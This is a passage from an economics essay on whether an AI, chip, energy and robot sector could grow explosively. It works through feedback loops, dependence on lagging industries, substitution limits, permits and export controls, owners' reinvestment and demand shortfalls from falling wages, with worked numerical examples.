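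Taken at face value, the revenue figures mean that AI companies may already have crossed the threshold, but there are good reasons to doubt it. Some of the revenue growth would have happened without better models, because customers are still catching up with what older ones could do. Investors fund most of the companies' spending, so the amount of computing they buy depends on investors' expectations as much as on sales. The formula also assumes that extra revenue buys a proportional amount of extra computing. That is reasonable for one company, but if every AI company ordered more chips at once, the price would rise until chipmakers could expand. Chipmakers have largely kept up so far, with the world's AI computing capacity doubling about every seven months, but they would find this much harder if the growth rate of demand kept rising.

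The money loop can therefore speed up AI progress without growth in the whole economy, but that progress depends on how fast people or robots can build chip plants and power stations. The loop also depends on customers, most of whom are in the lagging industries.

### Why an acceleration might fade or stay narrow

A loop that is strong enough today might weaken later. Suppose training an AI system involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Eliminating that process's computing needs would double overall efficiency, after which progress would stall. Some improvements also have low limits. If a program already uses a chip at 50% of its potential, it can become at most twice as fast on that chip. Cunningham and colleagues expect *growth spurts* of this kind, because AI will probably help more with problems whose solutions are easy to check.

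A lack of computing could stop the software loop in another way. Some evidence suggests that algorithmic progress has been faster for the largest AI systems than for small ones, by a factor of about 2.5 a year compared with 1.5. If new algorithms only help when they are given more computing, an AI company with a fixed number of chips would eventually be unable to use its discoveries. It isn't clear whether the difference is inherent to algorithms or a result of what researchers chose to work on. Companies that expected to have more chips every year had little reason to look for methods that worked well without the extra chips.

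The time each round of the loop takes also matters. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) concludes that growth towards infinity at a fixed date is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. Growth can also be faster than exponential, with a rate that keeps rising, without ever reaching infinity. Suppose each round takes six months, and the first multiplies AI capability by 2, the second by 4, the third by 8, and so on. After five years, capability is about 36 million billion times its initial level, but still finite. With growth this fast, the difference from infinite growth may not matter much in practice. It does matter for a robot factory, whose rounds take a year or two and can't multiply output by nearly so much.

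The fast sector could also get much better at AI research without getting much better at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish *narrow* capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from *broad* ones, which raise economic output. The software loop requires only narrow capabilities. An AI system might learn to write far more efficient training programs and still be unable to fix a jammed conveyor belt. Software would then accelerate while the sector's physical growth stayed as given in Binder's tables. Cunningham and colleagues consider narrow acceleration more likely in the near term, though they think a narrow system could also discover methods that quickly made AI better at everything.

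### What AI companies report about their own research

AI companies have published several figures that suggest very fast adoption in their own research. All of them are self-reported. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the company says Claude now writes most of its code. Anthropic also reports that the number of lines of code each engineer adds per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. When it compared AI with human researchers on research decisions, its Claude Mythos Preview model made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models from 2025. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. (A share can't exceed 100%, so it must have started below 1%.)

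These figures are good evidence that AI companies use AI far more intensively than the ordinary firms in the Census surveys, but much weaker evidence that research has sped up by a similar factor. Producing eight times as many lines of code does not mean making eight times as much progress, and the same Anthropic report describes human review of code as the new constraint. If writing code took half of researchers' time and became eight times faster, their work as a whole would be only 1.8 times faster.

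Outsiders can't easily check how large the effect is. Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself* argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring it requires evidence from inside the companies. Companies publish almost nothing about how much they spend on running AI for research, which is one of the figures Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish. Cunningham and colleagues also have almost no evidence for the second number in their calculation, because studies of how much AI helps researchers do not relate the gains to measured capability.

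These figures show rapid automation of office work in one part of the fast sector, where companies have plenty of training data and can test most results on a computer. None of the figures cover chip plants, power stations or robot factories.

### Learning from data inside a fast core

The rest of the sector would have to produce much of its own training data. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, model an economy in which doing a task generates data that make machines better at that task and, to some extent, at similar ones. Data from assembling motors, for example, would help machines assemble pumps.

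If some industries learn a lot from one another but share little of that knowledge with the rest, the model produces an economy much like the one in the fast-sector claim, in which this core automates quickly while people still do most of the work elsewhere. Stronger links within the core can even delay automation outside it, because capital earns more where machines are already productive.

When capital is fixed, the share of tasks done by people eventually shrinks very slowly. If it fell in inverse proportion to time, going from 10% to 1% would take nine times as long as reaching 10% did. When the economy can accumulate capital, growth in the model eventually becomes explosive, even if tasks are poor substitutes for one another and extra data bring steeply diminishing returns. Farboodi and colleagues prove that output would then become infinite in finite time, but this result applies to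 the model's long run and gives no date for a real economy. How long the rest of the economy lags depends on how strongly the core's industries reinforce one another and how slowly useful data reach other industries.

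## What would the sector still need from the lagging industries?

Fast learning inside a core of industries doesn't help if the core runs out of something that only industries outside it make. How serious this is depends on what the core buys from them, how much of it, and whether it could do without.

### When can a group of industries grow alone?

A group of industries is *self-sufficient* if it makes every input it needs, directly or indirectly. Suppose robot makers buy steel, steelmakers buy iron ore, and miners buy explosives. These three industries are not self-sufficient as a group, because without explosives the mines would soon stop, then the steel mills, then the robot factories. Adding the explosives industry makes the group self-sufficient only if the group already includes that industry's suppliers. Inputs also include machines, buildings and their replacements.

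In the matrices behind the von Neumann growth rate, each column lists what one industry uses. A group of industries is self-sufficient if its columns have zeros in every other industry's row. Such a group can grow at its own von Neumann rate, whatever happens to the rest of the economy.

The economist Piero Sraffa drew a closely related distinction in *Production of Commodities by Means of Commodities* (1960) between basic products, which are used directly or indirectly to produce every commodity, and non-basic products, which are not (Roncaglia, *Basic and Non-Basic Products*, 2009). Electricity is basic, while racehorses are non-basic because breeders use them to produce more racehorses but no steel mill depends on them. If breeding racehorses became ten times as expensive, steel would not become more expensive or scarcer. The basic products are the smallest group that can be produced without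 inputs from outside the group, and every larger self-sufficient group includes all of them. A fast sector that lacks even one basic industry must therefore keep buying from outside.

This is a good reason to ignore many slow service industries. Binder accepts that people may go on working as babysitters and singers, but neither service is used to build robots. However, the argument holds only if the core employs nobody. A chip plant with human technicians indirectly needs their food, housing and child care, and von Neumann's original model counted workers' necessities among the inputs.

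Sraffa's distinction also doesn't account for how much an industry buys. If a steel mill spends one dollar in ten thousand on lawyers, legal advice counts as a basic product. In a detailed official table, nearly every business service would probably qualify, so the distinction alone can't show which purchases would hold the sector back.

Rebelo (1990), in *Long Run Policy Analysis and Long Run Growth*, shows how small the self-sufficient part of an economy can be. (The paper appeared as a journal article in 1991.) In his basic model, consumer goods require capital and a fixed amount of land, but new capital requires only existing capital. Let A be the new capital that one unit of capital can produce in a year, δ the fraction that wears out, and φ the part of the capital stock that makes consumer goods. The stock then grows at

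A(1 − φ) − δ,

which doesn't depend on land at all. With A at 0.7, δ at 0.1 and φ at one half, capital grows at 0.25 a year. If capital has a weight of 0.4 in making consumer goods, consumption grows at 0.10. A country with twice as much land would consume more at every date, but it would not grow faster.

Growth also continues if some capital goods need land, as long as a core of other capital goods can be produced without using land, directly or indirectly. No real industry meets this condition exactly, since every factory stands on land and uses minerals. But Rebelo's result concerns growth that never ends. Ten doublings would make a sector about a thousand times as large, so an input plentiful enough for ten doublings wouldn't prevent explosive growth up to that point.

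### Does Binder's sector pass the test?

Binder's claim that the sector needs nothing from the non-automated economy follows from how he sets up his calculation, not from the data.

Part 1 of Binder's series, for example, bases the purchases of data centres on the accounts of US data-processing firms, which spend about 45% of their revenue on goods and services from other industries, including property, advertising and computer services. Electricity accounts for only 3.8% of revenue, even after Binder raises the official figure of 0.8% to reflect the needs of AI. He keeps the other purchases and assumes that the suppliers have automated too, which leaves no non-automated economy to buy from.

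To find out what a fast sector would need from industries that had not automated, we can split the table. Let M = A + D + gB, using the input-output matrices. Each column of M lists everything an industry takes in per unit of output when it grows at rate g, including inputs, replacements and new capital. Sorting the industries into fast (F) and lagging (L) divides M into four blocks:

| | Used by fast industries | Used by lagging industries |
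|---|---|---|
| **Made by fast industries** | M_FF | M_FL |
| **Made by lagging industries** | M_LF | M_LL |

Binder's claim holds if M_LF is zero. If it isn't, the fast sector's output x_F requires the lagging industries to produce

(I − M_LL)⁻¹ M_LF x_F.

The inverse adds what the lagging suppliers need from one another. Suppose the fast sector spends 15 cents on lagging industries' products per dollar of its own sales, and those industries spend 25 cents per dollar of sales on each other's. Each dollar of the fast sector's sales then requires 0.15/(1 − 0.25), or 20 cents, of lagging output. If the fast sector's sales start at 2 and the lagging industries' at 98, the fast sector initially uses about 0.4% of the lagging industries' output. If it grows 70% a year and they grow 2%, it would use a tenth of their output after 6.3 years and half after 9.4.

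Neither of Binder's main models makes this split, since both automate every industry. The same government data would allow it, but the tables record what firms spend, including on things they could do without. A data centre that serves only robot factories could stop advertising, but it might have to shut down if it lost a coolant pump that costs much less than its advertising. Engineers would have to judge whether each large entry in M_LF, and many of the small ones, is essential.

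### An input that the sector can't replace

Small entries matter because the fast sector grows so much faster than its suppliers. Suppose it needs some outside input in fixed proportion to its output. It uses 1% of the supply at first and can take at most half, because other users or governments would refuse to give up more. If the sector grows 70% a year and the supply 2%, the sector reaches the limit after

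ln(50) / ln(1.70/1.02) = 7.7 years.

By then, the sector is 58 times its original size. If it began with 2% of total output and prices didn't change, it would now produce about half. Total growth would have risen above 30% within the previous year, but would then fall to 2% because the sector could grow no faster than its supply of the input. The next table varies how much of the input the sector uses at the start.

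| Share of the supply used at first | Years until the sector uses half | Growth of the sector by then | Sector's share of total output by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 12.2 | 636-fold | 91% |
| 1% | 7.7 | 58-fold | 51% |
| 10% | 3.2 | 5.3-fold | 9% |
| 25% | 1.4 | 2.1-fold | 4% |

An input that the sector already uses heavily could therefore stop its growth before the sector had a large effect on total growth, while inputs it hardly uses today would become limits only later. Using the whole supply instead of half would delay the limit by only 1.4 years. Faster growth in supply would help somewhat more. If supply grew 10% a year, the sector in the main example would reach its limit after nine years.

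The sector can continue to grow beyond the limit if it learns to use less of the input. Its yearly growth is then

(1 + growth of the supply) / (1 − yearly fall in use per unit of output) − 1.

To keep growing 70% a year while the supply of an input grows 2%, the sector would have to cut its use of that input per unit of output by 40% every year. AI developers have cut their use of computing faster than this, if software efficiency really triples each year. The hours that electricians spend on a building have not fallen at a comparable rate.

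### How far substitution softens the limit

In practice, most inputs have at least partial substitutes. The standard way to model this is a constant elasticity of substitution. Let N be the quantity of the scarce input and X the quantity of everything else, both relative to today, and let s be the scarce input's present share of costs. Relative to today, output is

[(1 − s) X^((σ−1)/σ) + s N^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

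If N stays constant while X grows without limit, output can rise at most by a factor of

(1/s)^(σ/(1−σ))

when the elasticity σ is below one. With an elasticity near zero, output can hardly rise at all. The table gives the maximum for other cases.

| Present share of costs | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.2-fold | 100-fold | 1,000,000-fold |
| 5% | 3.6-fold | 20-fold | 8,000-fold |
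| 20% | 2.0-fold | 5-fold | 125-fold |

Output growth slows well before output reaches its maximum. Consider aMODEL in which the scarce input is 1% of costs and its supply grows 2% a year, while all other inputs grow 70% a year. Output growth then falls roughly halfway to 2% after about four years if the elasticity of substitution is 0.3, nine years if it is 0.5 and 27 years if it is 0.75. A sector that needs about seven years to make total growth explosive would therefore have a serious problem at an elasticity of 0.3, but not at 0.75.

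The formula assumes that replacing the input gets harder and harder, but often a complete substitute is available at a higher price. In the earlier one-good example, the economy grows at 0.61 a year. Suppose it spends 2% of its output on an outside input and can make a substitute at five times the price. Switching to the substitute lowers growth to 0.50. At ten times the price, growth falls to 0.36, and it stops only if the substitute costs more than about 22 times as much as the input.

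An expensive replacement is therefore far better than none, because it lowers the growth rate once, while an irreplaceable input eventually limits the whole sector's growth to that of one supplier. Vertical integration (making an input in-house instead of buying it) works the same way. A robot company that opened its own transformer factory might spend several times the market price on each transformer at first and still grow quickly.

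### Weak links in the economy and in the supply chain

Jones and Tonetti build their forecasts on an elasticity of 0.3 between tasks. In their model, a machine can completely replace a worker at any task, but more output from one task can't make up for too little of another. They base the figure on studies of how easily capital replaces labour, which mostly find elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7. They treat these as upper bounds on the elasticity between tasks, because part of the measured substitution comes from automation itself. The income share of computers is consistent with a low elasticity. It rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% of business income in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, despite an enormous increase in computing power.

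With this elasticity, even limitless automation of part of the economy raises output surprisingly little. If machines became infinitely productive at half of all paid work, which accounts for about a third of GDP, output would rise by less than a fifth. If people always had to do 5% of tasks, automating the rest would raise output 3.6-fold. Growth would then fall to the rate at which people get better at their work, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year.

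These results describe total output, which includes everything people buy, but the fast sector's physical growth depends on a narrower set of tasks. Jones and Tonetti think people may keep some kinds of work for decades, including looking after a confused patient at night, teaching kindergarten and playing professional sports. None of these is needed to make robots. Two of their other examples, rewiring a renovated building and negotiating a delicate business deal, are more relevant, though a new factory is easier to wire than an old house. Weak links could therefore keep growth of the whole economy low for a long time without limiting robot production, unless they included a task that production depends on, such as repairing high-voltage transformers.

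Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the disagreement about AI and growth to these bottlenecks. The timing of automation also matters. When Jones and Tonetti let machines improve everywhere as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks stay human. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, expects automation to come earlier than Jones does, and therefore expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth can accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

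The two sides could agree on the mathematics and still disagree about the forecast. The literature review in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model in which growth explodes despite bottlenecks if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. This matches the earlier arithmetic, in which growth could continue only as fast as the sector reduced its need for the scarce input.

### One task in twenty

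By Binder's argument, production could still grow 20-fold before it needed more workers if people did only 5% of the tasks. Jones and Tonetti's formula gives only 3.6-fold for the same share. The results differ because the two make different assumptions about what happens to the displaced workers.

Jones and Tonetti's formula keeps the output of the human tasks constant. Binder assumes everyone moves into them, which gives 20 times as much of that work. With an elasticity of 0.3, combining the two assumptions could raise output 20 × 3.6 = 72-fold. The gain therefore depends heavily on whether displaced workers could do the jobs that remain. A warehouse packer can learn to clean machines in a week but would need years to learn to find defects in a chip plant.

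Binder also expects that engineers would probably have automated the last tasks by the time production had grown 20-fold, which would take five years at a growth rate of 0.6 a year. This is plausible if AI systems do most of the engineering, but it is a forecast about technology that the growth calculation neither supports nor undermines. It is also less reassuring about work that people keep for legal reasons, such as signing off a reactor design, because better robots wouldn't remove the legal requirement.

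*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) gives an economic reason to expect the important tasks to be automated first. Output can't grow indefinitely unless *bottleneck* work either grows with it or becomes infinitely valuable. *Supplementary* work can stay fixed without limiting output or becoming extremely expensive. Restrepo suggests that bottleneck work likely includes producing energy, maintaining infrastructure, logistics and science, while hospitality, design and the arts are probably supplementary.

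Restrepo assumes that AI can do any kind of work with enough computing, and that the supply of computing grows without limit. If only people did a bottleneck task, it would become ever scarcer relative to everything else, and its price would keep rising. Eventually, automating the task would be cheaper than paying people to do it, however much computing that took. Suppose an engineer earns $70,000 a year and an AI system that can do the same job costs $1 million. Nobody would use the system until the shortage of engineers had pushed the price of the work above $1 million. In Restrepo's model, all bottleneck work is eventually automated. Total output then grows as fast as computing does, even if people keep some supplementary jobs.

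The result usefully corrects the idea that one hard-to-automate task must stop growth forever, but it doesn't fully answer the worry about lagging suppliers. It applies to the long run and doesn't establish how long the expensive period would last. It also takes the growth of computing as given, though a shortage of chips or electricity might hold the sector back.

Restrepo's examples also show how much bottlenecks depend on institutions. He lists judicial work as probably supplementary, since an economy could keep growing without more of it. But for a factory whose building permit is before a court, the judge is a bottleneck. Rising prices don't help, because the company can't legally pay for a faster ruling or replace the judge with an AI system.

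### Electricity and grid connections

A factory or data centre that uses the public grid needs the grid operator to connect it, and the operator may first have to build new lines and substations. The fast sector can't do this work itself because it doesn't own the grid. But the sector includes energy companies, so it could avoid the grid by building its own power plants next to its factories.

That would cost more, because users of a grid share spare capacity, while a separate plant needs its own. Solar plants would also need enough batteries to supply power at night, which slows growth considerably in Binder's calculations. Gas plants avoid the storage problem but need turbines, which buyers already have to queue for. Electricity is hard to import over long distances, but data centres can move to where power is plentiful because their product travels by cable. Smelters and steel mills also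 need ore and transport, so fewer locations suit them.

How much grid capacity AI would need depends heavily on its efficiency. By Part 1's figures, a server that replaces the thinking of 130 employees draws about 12 kilowatts, or roughly 90 watts per employee. At that rate, replacing the thinking of all 160 million or so American workers would take about 15 gigawatts, around 3% of current average US power generation. If AI needed 65 times as much computing, as it might at first, it would use nearly twice the country's present generation, and a slow grid operator could delay the sector from the beginning. In the efficient case, most of the extra power would go to factories, and grid delays would become a problem later.

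### Memory chips and lithography

Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the world's computer memory, and they supply phone and laptop makers as well as data centres. Since late 2025, demand from AI companies has pushed up memory prices for phone and laptop makers too.

The fast sector could easily outbid other buyers of memory. Binder's $425,000 server replaces the thinking of employees who earn a combined $9.1 million a year. If memory makes up a tenth of the server's cost and its price rises tenfold, the server would cost about $810,000, still less than a tenth of those wages. A high price would therefore not stop the sector from buying memory, and it would encourage manufacturers to build more plants. But once the sector had bought most of what existing plants can make, its growth would depend on how fast the manufacturers expanded. If it already used a quarter of the supply, it would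 reach half in about 16 months at the growth rates of the earlier example.

Advanced lithography is harder to replace because only ASML makes extreme ultraviolet machines. The sector could try to build its own, but it would have to learn to make the mirrors, lasers and other parts that ASML buys from specialised suppliers. Robots and AI might shorten this work considerably, though nobody knows by how much. Taking machines from other buyers would also help less than taking memory from them, because most of the machines already make the kinds of chips the sector wants.

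The most realistic fallback is to use less advanced chips, which need more silicon and electricity for the same computing. If that made computing less than ten times as expensive and robots stayed cheap, growth would fall by less than the 40% or so in Part 1's tenfold case. A lack of new lithography machines would then slow the sector but not stop it. This would work only if manufacturers could expand production of older chips quickly and AI systems ran well on them. The fallback is much weaker if AI still needs far more computing than Binder assumes.

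### Builders, roads and ports

Skilled construction is probably the hardest of these inputs for a sector that automates only AI, chips, energy and robots. A robot factory needs electricians, pipefitters and crane operators before it can produce anything. The sector can't import a finished building, but it can import large parts of one or make them in its own factories.

Under the formula for scarce inputs, the sector could grow 31% a year if the number of skilled builders available to it grew 5% a year and each new plant took 20% less skilled work on site than a year earlier. That is fast by ordinary standards but less than half the 70% in the main example. Before this limit applied, the sector could hire builders away from other projects for a few years.

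AI could also help before robots are good enough by directing human workers, as *The Industrial Explosion* describes. An office worker with a headset and step-by-step instructions might soon be able to install cable trays, though perhaps not high-voltage switchgear. Many places let only qualified electricians do certain work, so licensing rules would limit this approach and account for part of the shortage of builders.

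Transport looks easier to bring into the sector. The sector would be making autonomous trucks and cranes anyway, and it could place suppliers next to one another so that goods travel less far. Roads, ports and water systems are harder. About a fifth of the capital stock in Binder's tables belongs to governments, which don't normally build a road quickly just because a company is willing to pay for it. The sector could build private roads and railways on its own land, but it would still need access to public land between its sites and coastal land for ports.

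### Permits, land and moving elsewhere

Land is the clearest example of an input that nobody can make, so the sector can't meet an exact self-sufficiency condition. At roughly two hectares per megawatt, solar farms that produced as much electricity as the United States now generates would cover about 0.4% of the country. After seven more doublings, they would cover more than half. Land would therefore start to matter only after several doublings, and the sector could use nuclear power where land was scarce. Getting permission to use a particular piece of land would be harder for a company than finding enough land.

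Long waits for permits slow growth by tying up capital, and costly permit conditions slow it by making every plant more expensive. Rebelo analyses the second effect for taxes and thinks the results suggest how other policies would work. In his model, a tax on investment permanently lowers the growth rate, while a tax on consumption lowers only the level of consumption. If a unit of capital makes 0.7 units a year and a tenth of it wears out, a 25% tax on new capital reduces the yearly return on investment from 0.60 to 0.46. A permit process that added 25% to the cost of every factory would have a similar effect, and the sector would still grow fast. But if a permit is refused outright, no amount of extra spending gets the factory built in that place.

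Binder thinks refusals would fail because the sector would move elsewhere. If one US state banned the robots, companies would build in the next state, and if the United States banned them, China would gain a vastly larger industrial base. Even if both countries agreed to stop, they would have to prevent every other country from importing or developing the technology. He also argues that many countries have enough raw materials to build an enormous industrial base once they no longer need workers.

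Starting in a smaller country would delay the sector less than one might expect, and would not limit it permanently. Suppose the country's industries could provide only a twentieth of the initial capital that a large country's could. At a growth rate of 0.6 a year, the sector would make up the difference in ln(20)/0.6, or about five years, though that is a serious delay for investors.

The estimate assumes that the whole loop can operate in the new location. A US state that welcomes data centres can usually get chips, transformers and mining equipment from elsewhere in the country without asking another government. A small country would have to import most of these things at first, and exporters can refuse to sell. The Netherlands does not allow ASML to ship its extreme ultraviolet machines to China. AI software can face export controls too. Binder mentions that the US government temporarily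 imposed them on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a few days after its release.

Moving would therefore help the sector more against local opposition than against an export ban by the countries that make the scarcest equipment. A government that wanted to stop the sector would probably achieve more by controlling exports of lithography machines than by refusing to license robot factories at home. The controls would work only if the few countries able to supply the equipment kept to them, and only until the sector found substitutes or built up its own production.

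## Who would buy and pay for the sector's output?

Even if the sector could get every machine and permit it needed, somebody would have to buy what it made. A mill sells steel to a carmaker, and the steel is worth making only because families want cars. If a sector doubles its output every year, its customers have to want twice as much each year and be able to pay for it. A family with two cars and a laundry robot might not want any more of either, and a family that has lost its wages couldn't afford them. On this view, output can't grow faster than people's wants or incomes for long. Hammond makes one version of this argument, warning that profits would collapse if owners only ever bought more capital.

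Binder replies that people are still far from having enough. Bringing everyone in the world to the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Cheap production would also make new things affordable, such as custom-built mansions and round-the-clock personal care. But a tenfold increase is only 3.3 doublings, which would take five and a half years if the economy doubled every 20 months, so this reply applies only to the early years of an industrial explosion.

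People may also come to want things that don't exist yet. Trammell, in *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, imagines a society whose only consumer good is horses. Its economists could measure how much people gained from more horses, but their data would contain nothing about cars or antibiotics. Predictions of satiation based on today's products may be too pessimistic for the same reason.

New products take time to catch on, though, because people have to hear about them, try them and fit them into their lives. There is no obvious reason to think people could do this twice as often every year. Some may also insist on food, care or music from human beings, a preference Erdil and Besiroglu list among the arguments against explosive growth. If the sector kept doubling anyway, consumers would probably buy a shrinking share of its output.

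### Sales inside the sector

Businesses as well as households can buy the sector's output. Chipmakers need electricity, power companies need robots to build solar farms, and robot makers need chips. Suppose the sector's final output in one year is worth 100 and it employs nobody, so its owners receive the whole 100 as income. They spend 20 on consumption and 80 on new machines and buildings. The sector has sold everything it made, although no wage earner bought any of it. If its capacity grows by half, it can sell the next year's output of 150 in the same way, provided the owners spend 30 on consumption and 120 on new machines and buildings.

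This answers the claim that production must stop once households have enough, but it doesn't guarantee sales, because owners can also hold on to their money. If they keep 30 in cash and nobody borrows it, 30 of the 100 stays unsold. A sector that sells mostly to itself is also unusually sensitive to investors' confidence. In this example, cutting investment orders by a quarter would directly reduce the sector's sales by a fifth. In the United States today, where private investment is about 18% of GDP, the same cut would directly reduce GDP by about 4.5%.

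The owners also need a reason to order the 120. A machine that only ever helps make other machines benefits nobody, so the owners must expect the expansion to benefit them eventually.

### How much would owners reinvest?

The Ramsey model, which came up earlier in connection with saving during the build-up, goes back to an article that Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, published in 1928. In its modern form, his rule for saving is

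g = (r − ρ) / η.

Here g is the growth rate of consumption and r is the return on investment. Impatience, ρ, is the rate at which people discount consumption because it comes later or because they might not live to enjoy it. η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Someone whose consumption doubles values one more unit half as much if η is 1, and about a third as much if η is 1.5.

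The rule compares consuming a unit now with investing it for a year. Investing earns a return of r, but people discount later consumption by ρ because they are impatient, and by a further ηg because they will be consuming more by then and will value each extra unit less. They gain by saving more until r equals ρ + ηg. With a return of 5%, impatience of 2% and an η of 1.5, consumption grows 2% a year, roughly the usual rate in rich countries.

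In a fully automated economy, the return on capital is the von Neumann growth rate, because that is how much new capital each unit can produce in a year. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder uses Ramsey's rule to get the fall in growth mentioned earlier, from 0.59 to 0.32 a year under emergency plant use. Output then doubles in about 2.2 years. If plants never stop, growth falls from 0.95 to 0.57 a year, and output doubles in 1.2 years. An impatience of 0.10 and an η of 1.5 reproduce both results to within rounding. Owners then reinvest 54% to 60% of what remains after replacing worn-out capital.

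The table shows how growth at emergency use depends on these two numbers.

| | ρ = 0.02 | ρ = 0.10 | ρ = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| η = 1 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| η = 1.5 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| η = 2 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

Estimates of η mostly lie between 1 and 2, and Binder cites a survey of more than 200 economists in which the average was 1.35. Impatience is harder to estimate. A value of 0.30 would fit owners who thought they had a one-in-four chance each year of losing everything to war, confiscation or another catastrophe. Even at that value, output would double every 2.4 to 4.8 years.

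Binder also says, more simply, that an economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months, and so would the flow of goods and services to consumers. Halving the rates of 0.59 and 0.95 gives doubling times of about 28 and 18 months, so his figure fits an economy whose plants run almost nonstop.

These calculations assume that owners consume the same kinds of goods that the sector produces. If they also want things that require human work, machines lose value relative to those things, which lowers the return on investment. Take the earlier case where machines alone build machines, but consumer goods need both machines and people, with an elasticity of one. If machines have a weight w in making consumer goods, Ramsey's rule has the stock of machines growing at

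(r − ρ) / (1 − w + wη).

With w at one third and the other numbers as before, the stock of machines grows at 0.42 a year while consumption grows at only 0.14. The stock grows faster than in the table because consumption rises so slowly that people still value more of it. If the elasticity were 0.5, consumption would approach a ceiling, but the stock of machines would still grow at about 0.25 a year in the long run. Each new machine would add very little to consumption, but building it would also require giving up very little. Limits on what people can enjoy therefore slow physical growth less than one might expect, though they severely limit its value to consumers.

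### Competition, rivalry and patience

Ramsey's rule describes owners who invest only to consume more later. Companies also invest to keep up with one another. If a robot maker pays out its profits while a competitor builds a second factory, the competitor may end up with lower costs and most of the customers. Binder expects the companies and countries that control the machines to reinvest most of their output for this reason, and his interview with Forethought covers why competition would make deliberately slow growth unstable. I find this more convincing for countries than for companies, because competition also lowers prices, and a company that sees too many factories in its market will usually stop building them.

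If economies double every year, a country with a two-year head start would have four times its rival's production. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, another interview, covers the argument that twice a rival's GDP could mean 30 years of technological advantage, enough for military dominance. A government that believed this might pay for factories no consumer needed. But it would also want weapons, which don't add to production capacity. An economy that spent half its output on arms would grow no faster than one whose people consumed that half. Rivalry could therefore keep the sector supplied with orders while its growth stayed far below the maximum rate.

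Some owners might have aims they could never finish, such as scientific computing, building ever larger monuments or spreading a religion. If the last unit of spending is worth as much to them as the first, η is zero, and they do best by reinvesting everything and starting to spend only at some distant date.

A few such owners could eventually matter a great deal. *Frank Ramsey's A Mathematical Theory of Saving* notes that Ramsey used differences in patience to explain inequality in wealth. Suppose the owners of 1% of the sector reinvest everything and their holdings grow at 0.59 a year, while everyone else's grow at 0.33. The first group would own half of the sector after about 17 years. This shift is too slow to affect the first few doublings, and a government could tax or confiscate the growing fortunes. Without such intervention, the sector's reinvestment share would tend to rise over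 time, even if most owners lost interest in further growth.

### If wages fall

A young sector can't rely on its owners alone to buy its output, because it sells mostly to ordinary firms and households. Automation could reduce those customers' incomes. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026) models how this could cause a recession during a productivity boom, as a stress test rather than a forecast.

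In Chen's model, a firm gives a task to AI whenever AI is cheaper than paying a person to do it. Each firm saves money, but together they reduce the wages people spend on all firms' products. Sales fall short of expectations, profit margins shrink, and firms automate more tasks to cut costs. The share of automated tasks follows an S-shaped curve and levels off at about 48% in the central case. New kinds of work, such as checking AI output, offset some of the lost wages.

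The mechanism depends on workers spending a larger share of their income than owners do. Suppose workers spend 80% and owners 20%. If labour's share of income falls from 60% to 40%, consumption falls from 56% to 44% of output. Output would have to rise by 27% to keep consumption at its old level. Chen thinks office workers are especially important because the best-paid fifth of Americans account for an estimated 47% to 65% of consumer spending, and many of them have jobs that AI could do.

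If new work appears quickly enough, labour's share of income doesn't fall. With faster automation, it declines and then settles at a lower level. Chen concludes that above a critical rate of AI progress, the share would fall to zero in finite time unless governments intervened. Slow adoption and rapid creation of new work make this outcome less likely.

The result about a collapse to zero deserves little weight. In the proof that Chen outlines, weaker demand helps to stabilise labour's share, but the argument works only if weaker demand destabilises it. There is also no economic reason for the model's assumption that the fractions of income that workers and owners spend always add up to one. More importantly, the spiral depends on falling consumption, but investment is also part of demand. In the example above, consumption falls by 12% of output. If owners spent that 12% on new factories,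 total sales wouldn't fall.

A shortfall in demand seems most likely if AI replaces many office workers before robots are good enough to be worth building in large numbers. Owners would then have higher profits but few factories worth investing in. If robots already worked well, owners could invest the extra profits in building more of them.

Lower prices would also help workers whose pay falls. Chen accepts that cheaper legal or financial advice could reach people who couldn't afford it before. If wages fell 20% and prices fell 30%, a worker could buy 14% more. However, debts don't shrink when prices fall. A household that earned 100 and paid 30 towards its mortgage had 70 left to spend. If its income fell to 80, it would have 50 left, which at the lower prices would buy about as much as 71 did before, so almost all of the gain would disappear. If prices fell only 20%, the household could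 buy about 11% less than before. Americans owe about $13 trillion on their homes, and lenders approved those mortgages assuming that borrowers' pay would stay fairly stable.

Slow adoption in other industries partly helps the case that a fast-automating sector could lead explosive growth. As long as most firms keep most of their staff, households keep their wages, and the sector keeps its customers while it is too small to rely on its own demand.

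### Who pays for the expansion today?

The fastest-growing part of the fast sector now sells mainly to outsiders. Large cloud companies buy chips, put them in data centres and rent out the computing. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the 2026 investment plans of Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta. The total rose from at least $640 billion in January to between $720 billion and $740 billion at the end of October. That is a bit more than 2% of US GDP, although the companies spend some of it abroad. Microsoft recently cut its plan by $5 billion because other companies delivered capacity late, which suggests supply is still a constraint.

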